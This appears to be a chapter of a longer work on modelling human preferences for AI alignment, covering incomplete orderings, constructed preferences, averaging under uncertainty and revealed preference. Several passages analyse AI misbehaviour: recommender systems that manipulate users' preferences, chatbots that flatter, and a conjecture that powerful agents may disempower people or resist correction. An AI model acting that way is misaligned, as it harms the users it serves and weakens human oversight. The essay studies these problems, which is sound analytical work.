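Halevy and colleagues criticise the payment scheme because it doesn't guarantee that people do best by answering honestly. They add that someone who would like to randomise can't indicate this to the algorithm. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that the scheme doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation, and rely on the checks above to show that people answered honestly.

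They also make a much larger claim, that 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. Each participant answered the same questions again without the "same" and "don't know" options, and 14 per cent of stated preferences reversed. The 98 per cent figure counts every reversal as a hidden gap in preferences. In support, they found that people reversed most on the questions that other people said they couldn't answer, with correlations of about 0.8.

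This figure is very weak evidence that people's preferences have gaps. Each person stated around 45 preferences, and someone with a 7 per cent chance of reversing each one at random would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Mistakes are likely to be that common. When one gamble paid more whatever happened, 11 per cent of answers failed to rank it higher, and nobody has a gap in their preferences there. The correlations are more interesting but still inconclusive, because people with complete preferences would also make most of their mistakes on hard questions.

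Forcing people to choose also raised the share of choices that broke transitivity. When people could call a pair tied or unrankable, the share was 1.7 per cent counting only strict preferences, or 3.3 per cent counting ties as well. When they had to choose, it was 4.0 per cent. Of the violations in the forced choices, 29 per cent involved a pair that the same person had called tied or unrankable when free to do so, compared with 22 per cent of the cases where transitivity held.

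How many people report gaps in their preferences depends heavily on what they give up by doing so. In Nielsen and Rigotti's survey of earlier work, about 10 per cent of people said "I don't know" in experiments where the experimenter then chose for them. In another study, 87 per cent marked themselves as unsure when they could still set the point at which they would switch from one option to the other.

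A complete utility function with some noise is therefore a fair approximation for simple money gambles, and Nielsen and Rigotti reach a similar conclusion about forced choices. They expect more gaps in people's preferences when the comparisons are harder. In a version with hidden payoffs and deliberately confusing formulas, 76 per cent of participants reported at least one gap. Those gaps could reflect missing information as well as unsettled preferences, so the result doesn't show how often people would fail to rank two lives as different as Mara's even if they understood both.

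### Made up or discovered

Slovic (1995) argued in *The Construction of Preference* that people often have no ranking stored in memory. They work one out when asked, and how they do it depends on the question. On this account, a person who chooses the likely win but prices the long shot higher has formed two different preferences over the same bets, without misreporting either.

The thesis allows for some preferences that aren't made up on the spot. In a 2006 book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic expect people to construct preferences mainly when the options are unfamiliar, when choosing one means giving up an advantage of another, or when people have to turn feelings into numbers. Mara's choice meets at least the first two conditions, while a preference for more money over less meets none.

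People can base the price they would pay for a good on an arbitrary number and still rank similar goods consistently. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had 55 students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for various goods. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, yet over 95 per cent of the students offered more for the better of two wines. Later experimenters, including Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis in 2012, found much weaker effects on prices, so prices may be less arbitrary than the 2003 study suggested.

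Plott, who had failed to make preference reversals disappear, proposed a more hopeful view in 1996, called the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first, but that practice, feedback and real incentives lead them to choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. On this view, one-off experiments mostly study people who are new to the task.

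Some evidence suggests that people's choices become more consistent with experience. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a money pump to take money from people who reversed their preferences, and the reversals largely stopped after a few rounds. Even practice without feedback may help. In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent choice in the forced group fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, although participants had learned nothing new about the headsets.

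People can become more consistent with practice without discovering what they wanted all along. They may make up a ranking at the first few menus and then remember it. If practice reveals existing preferences, the conditions in which people practise shouldn't affect the preferences they end up with. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, found that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the prices people had seen in earlier rounds, so the market had created at least some of the preferences it seemed to reveal.

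People may construct their rankings from something steadier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats preferences as built from reasons and values, and suggests studying how people do or don't trade one value off against another. Mara's concern for her father and her ambition at work might both stay constant while her answers to her friend go back and forth. That would be hard to distinguish from an incomplete ordering, which also combines several fixed standards that disagree. The difference would show only when she had to decide. If she constructs her preferences, choosing could give her a view about which life is better, whereas if her ordering has a gap, she could still have no view after choosing.

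Practice won't settle this choice for Mara, because she will probably get to make it only once. Plott's hypothesis applies best to bets and purchases that people can repeat until they learn what they like.

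## Orderings that vary with time and context, and uncertainty about them

Mara's friend may get different answers in different months because Mara's preferences have changed. What she wants can depend on the date, her circumstances and what she knows, so a full description of her goals needs many orderings. Nobody, including Mara, knows exactly what those orderings are, so the description also needs to assign probabilities to them.

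### A family of orderings

A *parameter* is anything an ordering depends on. The most important parameters are the person *i*, the date *t*, the context *c* and the information held *k*. Each setting *p* = (*i*, *t*, *c*, *k*) has its own preorder ≽<sub>*p*</sub>, which may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. X ≽<sub>*p*</sub> Y means that world X is at least as good as world Y for person *i*, given *t*, *c* and *k*. A *family* contains one such ordering for every setting. A probability distribution over families represents uncertainty about the orderings, and each family's probability is the chance that all its orderings are correct.

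The ordering depends on the person, since Tom ranks A+ above S and Mara doesn't. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that it also depends on the date and the context. Teenagers care more than adults about novelty and their peers' approval, so Mara at 17 might have ranked A+ above S without hesitation. Older people put more weight on close relationships. Hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they feel about risk. Many people also plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach.

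The role of information is less obvious. Drapeau and Jamneshan (2018), in *Conditional Preference Orders and their Numerical Representations*, imagine someone choosing between a walk and a museum on a Sunday a month away. She can't rank them yet, because it depends on the weather and on who can come with her. But if the day is sunny and warm, she prefers the walk. They describe her with a single incomplete ordering that meets three conditions:

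- **Consistency.** If she prefers the walk given some event, she also prefers it given any more specific version of that event.
- **Stability.** If she prefers the walk when it's sunny and also when it's rainy, she prefers it when all she knows is that it will be one or the other.
- **Local completeness.** For any two options, there is some possible event, perhaps a very specific one, given which she can rank them.

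The usual alternative is a separate complete ordering for every event. Drapeau and Jamneshan point out that five yes-or-no uncertainties in a row would then require more than four billion orderings.

Local completeness means that enough information can always produce a ranking. That may be true of the walk and the museum, and of Mara if she is only waiting to hear whether her brother could look after their father. But it is false of her if she still wouldn't rank the two lives after learning everything about both.

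An ordering needs a parameter for time or context only when someone ranks the same pair of complete worlds differently at different times or in different contexts. Someone who wants soup on cold days and ice cream on hot ones can have one fixed ordering, because the weather is part of each world.

We assign probabilities to whole families of orderings because evidence about one setting usually bears on others. If we learn that Mara cares more about her father in March than we thought, we should expect the same in April.

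### A gap or a doubt

A gap in Mara's ordering, her own uncertainty about her ordering, and an observer's uncertainty about it can look alike from outside. To compare them, we again weight her career score by *w* and her family score by 1 − *w*. A+ (the job abroad with better pay) is then worth 1 + 3*w* and S (staying) is worth 3 − 2*w*, so A+ beats S exactly when *w* is above 0.4.

Suppose Mara has one definite weight, *w*, and an observer knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The observer should think it 75 per cent likely that she prefers A+ to S. Learning how she ranks A and S would change that estimate. A beats S only when *w* is above 0.5, so if she prefers A to S, she certainly prefers A+ to S. If she prefers S to A, her weight is between 0.3 and 0.5 and that chance falls to 50 per cent, though a few more questions would settle whether she prefers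 A+ to S.

Mara could be just as unsure of her own weighting, and a sister who has watched her make such choices for years might know it better than she does. The essay *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* lists several sources of doubt about one's most basic goals. For example, what people profess can conflict with what they do, and they may expect their goals to change.

Now suppose that Mara ranks one world above another only if it is worth more at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7. At a weight of 0.3, A+ is worth 1.9 and S is worth 2.4. At 0.7, A+ is worth 3.1 and S is worth 1.6. Neither world is worth more at every weight, so the two are incomparable. Even an observer who knew everything about Mara could not rank the pair, and would know that the gap is in her ordering.

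She still ranks many other pairs. If the salary abroad rose until the job's career score reached 6, the job would beat S at every weight in her range. If her range included every weight from 0 to 1, no salary would make the job beat S at all of them.

An observer can be unsure whether there is a gap. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Mara has a definite weight, with that probability spread evenly over the range as before, and a 40 per cent chance that she has the gap. Then there is a 45 per cent chance that A+ is better for her, a 15 per cent chance that S is better, and a 40 per cent chance that they are incomparable. If he ignored the last possibility, he would keep asking her to choose and would treat her inconsistent answers as mistakes.

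*Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* proposes that being uncertain about a goal requires a set of weights over possible goals and some way of shifting them. If the weights never shift, they define a single goal, the weighted sum. An observer who never revised his even spread over *w* would act exactly as if Mara's weight were 0.5. A gap in an ordering isn't uncertainty in this sense, because it has no weights over possible goals. Saying that Mara's ordering is what the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 agree on doesn't mean that 0.35 is as likely as 0.65, or that either is the right one.

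### Agreement and averaging

A machine acting for Mara could choose to accept only the rankings that every candidate ordering shares. If her ordering has a gap, this rule follows her ordering. If the machine is unsure which ordering is hers, the rule is very cautious, because it ignores how likely each candidate is and lets even one with a one-in-a-million chance of being right block any ranking.

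Requiring only 95 per cent agreement would remove that veto, but the result might not be transitive. For example, there might be 20 options and 20 equally likely candidate orderings, each ranking the options in the same circular order but starting from a different one. Then 95 per cent of the orderings would rank each option above the next, and 95 per cent would rank the last option above the first.

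The other approach is to average the candidates' utilities. If candidate *j* has probability *P*<sub>*j*</sub> and utility function *u*<sub>*j*</sub>, the value of a world X is Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P*<sub>*j*</sub> *u*<sub>*j*</sub>(X). This uses the probabilities and gives a complete ranking. But utilities have no fixed unit, so doubling one candidate's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged and doubles its influence on the average. Averaging therefore requires a common scale, which the candidate orderings don't provide.

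Suppose there is a 45 per cent chance that Mara cares only about career and a 55 per cent chance that she cares only about family. She can have A+ or S. One way to set the scale is to give each candidate's worst world 0 and its best world 1:

| World | Career candidate | Family candidate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A+ | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| S+ | 0.33 | 1 | 0.70 |

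S beats A+. Another way to scale the values is to give each candidate's values a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the four worlds. The career candidate then gives A+ 1.34 and S −1.34, and the family candidate gives A+ −1 and S 1. The average weighted by the candidates' probabilities is about 0.05 for A+ and −0.05 for S, so A+ wins. Both calculations use the same probabilities and preferences.

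The answer can change even if we keep to the first method. If we add a fifth world in which Mara has neither a good career nor any family life, scoring 1 and 0, it becomes the family candidate's worst world. That candidate's gap between S and A+ then shrinks from 1 to two-thirds, so A+ beats S, even though the fifth world was not an available option. The same problem arises when we weigh one person's conflicting preferences against each other.

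If we accept a common scale, averaging can also handle doubts and gaps together. Suppose Mara is equally likely to have a definite weight of 0.6 or the gap from 0.3 to 0.7. Averaging 0.6 with each weight in the gap gives weights from 0.45 to 0.65, all above 0.4, so A+ ranks higher. That seems reasonable, because A+ is better for her under one hypothesis and not worse under the other. The rule of full agreement would leave the pair unranked.

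### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that an AI shouldn't have a utility function if it makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as how to allocate medical care or how much risk a criminal defendant poses. He sets aside the best-known impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow's result about combining voters' rankings, because some of its assumptions may not apply to AI. He relies instead on two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations.

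According to the first, every complete ordering of populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. One is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The second theorem shows that four plausible conditions can't all hold. Start with a million people, all with a welfare of 100:

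1. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. By the Dominance Addition Condition, making existing people better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
2. Put everyone at 2 instead. By the Inequality Aversion Condition, this is at least as good, provided that enough people were at 1.
3. Raise everyone to 3. By the Egalitarian Dominance Condition, this is better, because everyone is equal and better off than before.
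4. Compare the result with the original million. By the Quality Condition, some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Let the original million be that population.

The first three steps imply that the huge population is strictly better than the original million, while the fourth implies that the million is at least as good as the huge population. This conflict arises for any ordering of worlds with different populations, including one person's. If Mara finds all four conditions convincing, no single utility function can represent all her convictions.

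Eckersley considers several ways to avoid the conflict. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ordering, and people's answers to a series of comparisons would contain the same conflict. Total and average welfare could be combined at a fixed exchange rate, but a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make average welfare irrelevant if technology allowed a far larger population. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

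His first proposal is an incomplete ordering, which he proves must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open. If only the fourth were open, transitivity through the other three would still rank the huge population above the million. Leaving the second and fourth open removes the contradiction. The ordering then fails the two conditions concerned, since each requires one population to be at least as good as another, but it doesn't rank them the opposite way. This gives some protection against a machine confidently doing what the conditions forbid, but the ordering satisfies only two of the four conditions, while a complete ordering could satisfy three.

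His second proposal is a probability distribution over complete orderings. Every complete ordering breaks at least one link in the cycle, so the links' chances of being broken must add up to at least 1. So in a cycle with *n* + 1 links, at least one link has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1) or more of being broken. For the four conditions above, that chance is at least 25 per cent.

Neither proposal determines what a machine should do. When two options are incomparable, Eckersley suggests that the machine could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the two as equally good, or do research, but he calls none of these ideal. If the machine has probabilities for which option is best, it could take the most probable one when that option leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask for help.

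He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain of their objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the second seems doubtful as stated. An agent that averages over a fixed set of objectives has a single objective in practice, so it may have as much reason to disempower others as an agent that is certain. An uncertain agent has a reason to leave people able to correct it only if it expects to learn from them.

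### When an action changes the preferences

Suppose Mara's weight on career is 0.35 today. If she goes abroad, it will rise to 0.6, and if she stays, it will fall to 0.2. Today she ranks S above A+, by 2.3 to 2.05. After some years abroad she would rank A+ above S, by 2.8 to 1.8, but after some years at home she would still rank S above A+, by 2.6 to 1.6. Whichever life she chooses, she will later be glad she chose it. We could compare the 2.8 she would give her life abroad with the 2.6 she would give her life at home, but only by assuming that the two possible future Maras use the same scale.

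*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. At each step, the outside world is in a state *s* and the person is in a "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. The machine takes an action *a*, which can change both, and a transition function gives the probabilities of the next *s* and *θ*. Each *θ* has a reward function *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, which scores every step as a person in that cognitive state would evaluate it.

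A policy specifies how the machine acts in each situation. It is optimal for *θ* if it gives the highest expected total of *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every *θ* the person could come to have.

In one of their examples, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives doing nothing 10 and being shown conspiracies −100. Converted Bob gives them −100 and 100. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals depend on which Bob evaluates them:

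| Whose evaluation counts | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

The first row shows the common-scale problem again. Doubling all of natural Bob's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged but makes the totals 60 and 0, so the machine should then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues describe natural Bob exaggerating his objection to protect himself and converted Bob exaggerating in response, with no end to the escalation.

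Making *θ* part of the state of the world doesn't settle which of Mara's orderings to use. Her preferences are part of her world anyway, so each of her orderings can already rank worlds by what she comes to want in them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their model. Once *θ* is in the state, the obvious choice is to use the evaluations people make at each step, which is the rule that converts Bob.

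### Eight rules and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
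| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have been without the machine | Gives up on helping preferences to improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Plans badly and can still influence people |
| Privileged reward | That of one version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
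| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the real-time rule. The standard way of training chatbots uses people's ratings of finished answers. This resembles the final rule, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

A machine that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have reason to change their later ones. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. The machine would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the machine would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped.

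Shortening the machine's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Under the real-time rule, the machine benefits from converting Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead. But clickbait pleases readers at once and disappoints them later, so a machine that plans only one step ahead will choose it, though it may not if it plans further ahead.

The paper proposes ParetoUD, which lets the machine use a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among those policies, the machine picks one that can't be improved for some version without making it worse for another. This is the rule of full agreement applied to a person's possible selves, so it needs no common scale. In Bob's case, the machine leaves him alone. The weakness of ParetoUD is that doing nothing always passes the test and is often the only policy that does. It also depends on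 deciding what counts as doing nothing, which is not obvious for a service that has to show its users something.

Another example shows why a better formula may not be enough. Diana is scrolling on the couch, and a machine can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, as she is now, but does when she is energised. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule based only on the mathematics must treat the two alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model may leave out whatever makes the difference, but doubt that anyone could find and measure everything relevant in practice.

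All these examples are very small, and in each one the machine is assumed to know every reward function and how each action changes it. Real machines would have to learn these things, so choosing a rule would be only part of the difficulty.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD is too cautious, because almost any useful system will influence what people want. They would let a machine pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within five limits:

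- **Inner coherence.** It shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person shouldn't strongly regret the course of events at the end.
- **Bounded influence.** It shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some reference policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape her preferences.
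- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Their model tracks beliefs separately from preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues put both into *θ*. Epistemic integrity can therefore serve as a criterion for distinguishing Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. Someone would still have to decide which beliefs are mistaken, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is poor.

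Other limits are weaker than they look. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob, once converted, would endorse his conversion. Bounded influence, as written, compares the *expected* preferences under two policies. A policy with an even chance of raising Mara's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 or lowering it to 0.2 leaves the expected weight at 0.5, so it would pass even though it was certain to change her preferences a great deal. Comparing the full range of possible results would fix this.

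Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and report no experiments with it. They leave open how to measure conflict and regret, how much of each to allow, and which reference policy to use. They acknowledge that a reference policy of not intervening is a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

The limits may not help much in choosing between advising Mara to go and advising her to stay. Either piece of advice could be truthful and change her gradually, and she would endorse either life afterwards. Inner coherence might favour one of them, but that depends on how much conflict she would feel abroad between her work and her concern for her father, and on how one measures it.

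## What choices reveal about a chooser assumed to be rational

Whatever rule a machine follows in serving Mara, it first has to find out what she wants, and most of the evidence is what she does. This is easiest if she never makes mistakes, meaning that she never chooses an option when, given her beliefs, she prefers another. Even then, her behaviour leaves parts of her preference ordering unsettled, and the mistakes real people make hide much more.

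### Two trips to the shop

The economist Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory in 1938, hoping to explain what consumers buy without assuming anything about their feelings. If Mara buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Samuelson's consistency condition, the *weak axiom*, requires that she never buy the other basket when she could have afforded the first.

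Suppose she buys coffee and tea in two different weeks and spends her whole budget each time.

| Week | Coffee price | Tea price | Basket | Spending | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $5 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 3 coffees, 1 tea | $7 | $8 |

A shopper buys 2 coffees and 4 teas in week 1, when a coffee costs $1 and a tea costs $2. In week 2 the prices are swapped, and she spends all of her $7 on 3 coffees and 1 tea. She could have bought the week 2 basket for $5 in week 1, so she reveals a preference for 2 coffees and 4 teas over 3 coffees and 1 tea. Her week 2 choice doesn't contradict this, because the week 1 basket would have cost $8 that week. She would have contradicted herself if she had spent $8 in week 2 and bought a second tea. She could then have afforded the week 1 basket, which she had chosen in week 1 when 3 coffees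 and 2 teas would have cost only $7.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out which lists of purchases fit a utility function. He had to exclude someone who is indifferent between all baskets, because she might buy anything. If Mara always wants a little more of something, a utility function fits her purchases if and only if they contain no cycle, meaning a chain in which she bought each basket when she could have afforded the next, and bought the last when she could have afforded the first with money to spare.

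Afriat's proof also shows how to build the function. For *c* coffees and *t* teas, one that fits Mara's purchases is

*u*(*c*, *t*) = the smaller of *c* + 2*t* − 5 and 5(2*c* + *t* − 7).

A basket costs *c* + 2*t* at week 1 prices, so with $10 she can't get a utility above 5, and her basket gives exactly 5. With $7 in week 2 she can't get above 0, and her basket gives exactly 0. In both weeks she bought the best basket she could afford.

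Changing the 5 in front of the bracket to 10 gives another function that fits equally well. But the original function ranks 5 coffees and 3 teas above 1 coffee and 6 teas, by 6 to 5, and the altered one reverses that order, by 8 to 6. More purchases would narrow the possibilities, but some tastes would always stay hidden. Afriat proved that if any such function fits a finite list of purchases, then so does a concave one, which never ranks both extremes above a mixture of them. So Mara might much prefer a week of only coffee or only tea to a week of both, and no list of purchases at fixed prices could prove it.

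An observer who saw her choose from every possible menu could infer more about her preferences. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use a version of the weak axiom that lets a chooser find several options on a menu acceptable. If her choices satisfy it, exactly one complete and transitive ordering explains them. But the number of possible menus grows from 15 with four worlds to over a million with twenty, so no observer ever sees them all.

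### Motives and menus

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that even consistent choices reveal preferences. In a story from his *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, then complains when he takes the large apple. Asked which he would have taken, the first boy says the small one. The second can't see why he is complaining, since he has the small apple. But the first boy would have taken it only out of politeness, and he wanted the large one.

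A choice can also depend on which other options are available. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen describes someone who will take an apple from a bowl of two but won't take the last one. She chooses an apple over nothing in the first case and nothing over an apple in the second, which breaks the weak axiom, even though her behaviour makes sense.

We can restore consistency by counting "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different worlds, since a world includes its history. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every feature of a decision becomes part of the options, each option is available in only one decision, and we can no longer infer anything from a choice about other decisions.

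Bernheim and Rangel therefore distinguish what a person experiences from the circumstances in which she chooses. The colour of a car belongs to the option, because it stays the same if somebody else chooses the car for her. The date of the choice, or the order in which a form lists the options, is an "ancillary condition". By this test, the rudeness of taking the last apple is ancillary, because it disappears if the host serves it to her. So the host can't infer from her refusal whether she would like the apple, which seems right. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may make this distinction differently.

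Some goals depend on how an outcome comes about. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2018), in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, consider a judge in a beauty contest who only wants to have voted for the winner. It would be a mistake to read her votes as preferences among the contestants, because they reveal which contestants she expected to be popular, not which she liked.

### One can, two explanations

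If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains tuna. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, uses this example to explain why a machine can't simply infer people's values from their behaviour.

The same trade-off arises when belief and desire come in degrees. Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella lowers Mara's utility by 5 units. If she thinks rain is 20 per cent likely and values staying dry in the rain at 40 units, the umbrella has an expected benefit of 8, so she takes it. If she thinks rain is 80 per cent likely and values staying dry at 10, the expected benefit is again 8, so her taking the umbrella is equally good evidence for either combination of belief and desire.

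Any set of choices that maximises expected utility can be explained by more than one pair of probabilities and utilities. Let *P*(*s*) be Mara's probability for state *s*, and *U*(*s*, *a*) the utility of act *a* in that state. The expected utility of *a* is the sum over states of *P*(*s*)*U*(*s*, *a*). An observer can replace *P* with different probabilities *Q*, as long as *Q* is positive wherever *P* is, and replace *U*(*s*, *a*) with *U*(*s*, *a*)*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*). Each product stays the same, so the new pair predicts the same choices. Savage could derive both probabilities and utilities from choices only because he assumed that a prize is worth the same in every state. Under that assumption, an observer can offer Mara bets on rain and work out how likely she thinks it is. The assumption fails if, say, money matters more to her when her father is ill.

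The philosopher David Lewis posed the problem in its most general form in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain state, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means by his words. One of Lewis's principles is that the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should make his behaviour reasonable. Both explanations of Ben's behaviour can pass that test. Another principle, charity, is that we should take Karl to believe and want what someone with his history ought to. Ben can read and the label says "anchovies", so charity favours the explanation that he wanted anchovies.

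Lewis was confident that if two quite different interpretations ever met all the known constraints perfectly, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints, but he didn't offer this as a proof. Charity also brings in assumptions about what it is reasonable to want, and nobody can observe these in Ben's behaviour. They are plausible for a shopper much like ourselves but would be less so for a very different mind. Steve Petersen makes the related argument in *Machines learning values* (2020) that looking at a computer's internal state is not usually enough to tell what it values.

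Background knowledge about Ben can help. De Font-Reaulx recommends models that start with probabilities for a person's beliefs and values, then update those probabilities based on the person's behaviour. Given the information that Ben hates anchovies, the machine can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can.

De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with what people value but never get to show. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can tell from other things he values, such as his health, that he wouldn't want one there. He proposes that machines do the same by treating the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the value it has through its effect on the chances of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and avoiding it 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then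 worth 15 to her, but it would be worth nothing if she believed she was immune.

This lets an observer predict values in situations where the person has never acted. Inferring values from actions is less secure. Miriam might get vaccinated because her employer requires it, so her vaccination doesn't establish that she minds the flu. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because he thinks it is harmless.

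### Telling a gap from a tie

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can reveal gaps in someone's preferences, where the person neither ranks two options nor considers them tied. Economists have often assumed that choices can't reveal this. Under Eliaz and Ok's test, two options are tied only if the person treats them alike in comparison with every other option. Ok and Tserenjigmid apply the test to choices that vary from one occasion to the next.

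Suppose Mara sometimes takes the job abroad (A) over staying (S) and sometimes the reverse. She always takes the same job with better pay (A+) over A, but she still sometimes takes S over A+. She therefore isn't indifferent between A and S, so the test identifies a gap in her preferences, as the small-improvement argument does.

Her choices break the weak axiom. When A, A+ and S are all available, she will take A+ or S but never A. But she has taken A when S was available, so the axiom requires her to accept A from any menu that contains it and from which she accepts S. Eliaz and Ok weaken this requirement so that it applies only if she has taken A in the presence of *every* option she accepts from that menu. She has never taken A when A+ was available, so her choices satisfy the weaker axiom.

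The test needs a suitable third option. If A and S were the only two worlds, it would classify them as tied, because there would be no third world to compare them with. It also ignores how often she picks each option. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss someone who picks *x* over *y* 99 per cent of the time. The test allows a tie, but it is more likely that she prefers *x* and occasionally slips or has a change of mood.

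She may also be experimenting. Suppose she usually takes her favourite option but takes her second choice one time in ten. Offered any two options, she sometimes takes each, as she would if they were tied or incomparable. But offered three, she never takes the worst, which neither ties nor incomparability can explain. If she occasionally tried every option on every menu, her choices would fit a tie between all the options.

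Another explanation is that Mara can't notice small differences. In a model based on Duncan Luce's work from the 1950s, someone prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A is worth 0, S 0.8 and A+ 1.5. Mara then prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against S, so she would behave as if she had a gap in her preferences even though she has a utility function.

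Her attitude to S+ (staying with better pay) rules this out. She prefers A+ to A and S+ to S, so each pay rise must exceed the threshold. If S is worth at least as much as A, S+ is better than A by more than the threshold, and she should always choose S+ over A. If A is worth at least as much as S, she should always choose A+ over S for the same reason. She does neither. An observer who wants to rule out insensitivity therefore needs an improved version of both options.

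Savage suggested a way to reveal when a person is indifferent between two options, which is to add a small amount of money to one of them. Danan (2006) formalised this idea in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, proving that observed behaviour determines a person's preferences if they are continuous, if there is always something she would like more, and if she always takes an option she strictly prefers.

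Letting people pick several items from a menu can also expose ties. In an experiment reported in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 participants could tick as many options as they liked in each of 50 menus of gift cards. At the end they chose again from one of those menus, and lost some cash if they took something they hadn't ticked. Anyone who had ticked the whole menu got a random item from it. For 100 participants, a complete ordering explained at least 35 of the 50 choices, compared with at most 25 for simulated people who chose at random. Of these 100 participants, 83 per cent had at least one tie in their best-fitting ordering. But someone who couldn't rank two gift cards might also tick both, and an analysis that looks only for complete orderings will count that as a tie.

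Outside the laboratory, an observer usually sees choices only from the menus people happen to face. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that with such limited data, testing for an incomplete ordering is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

### Rankings that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel rank options by what a person chooses, without asking what lies behind the choices. They rank *x* above *y*, written *x P\* y*, only if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, in any menu and under any ancillary condition that the analyst considers relevant. If she sometimes chooses each when the other is available, they leave the pair unranked.

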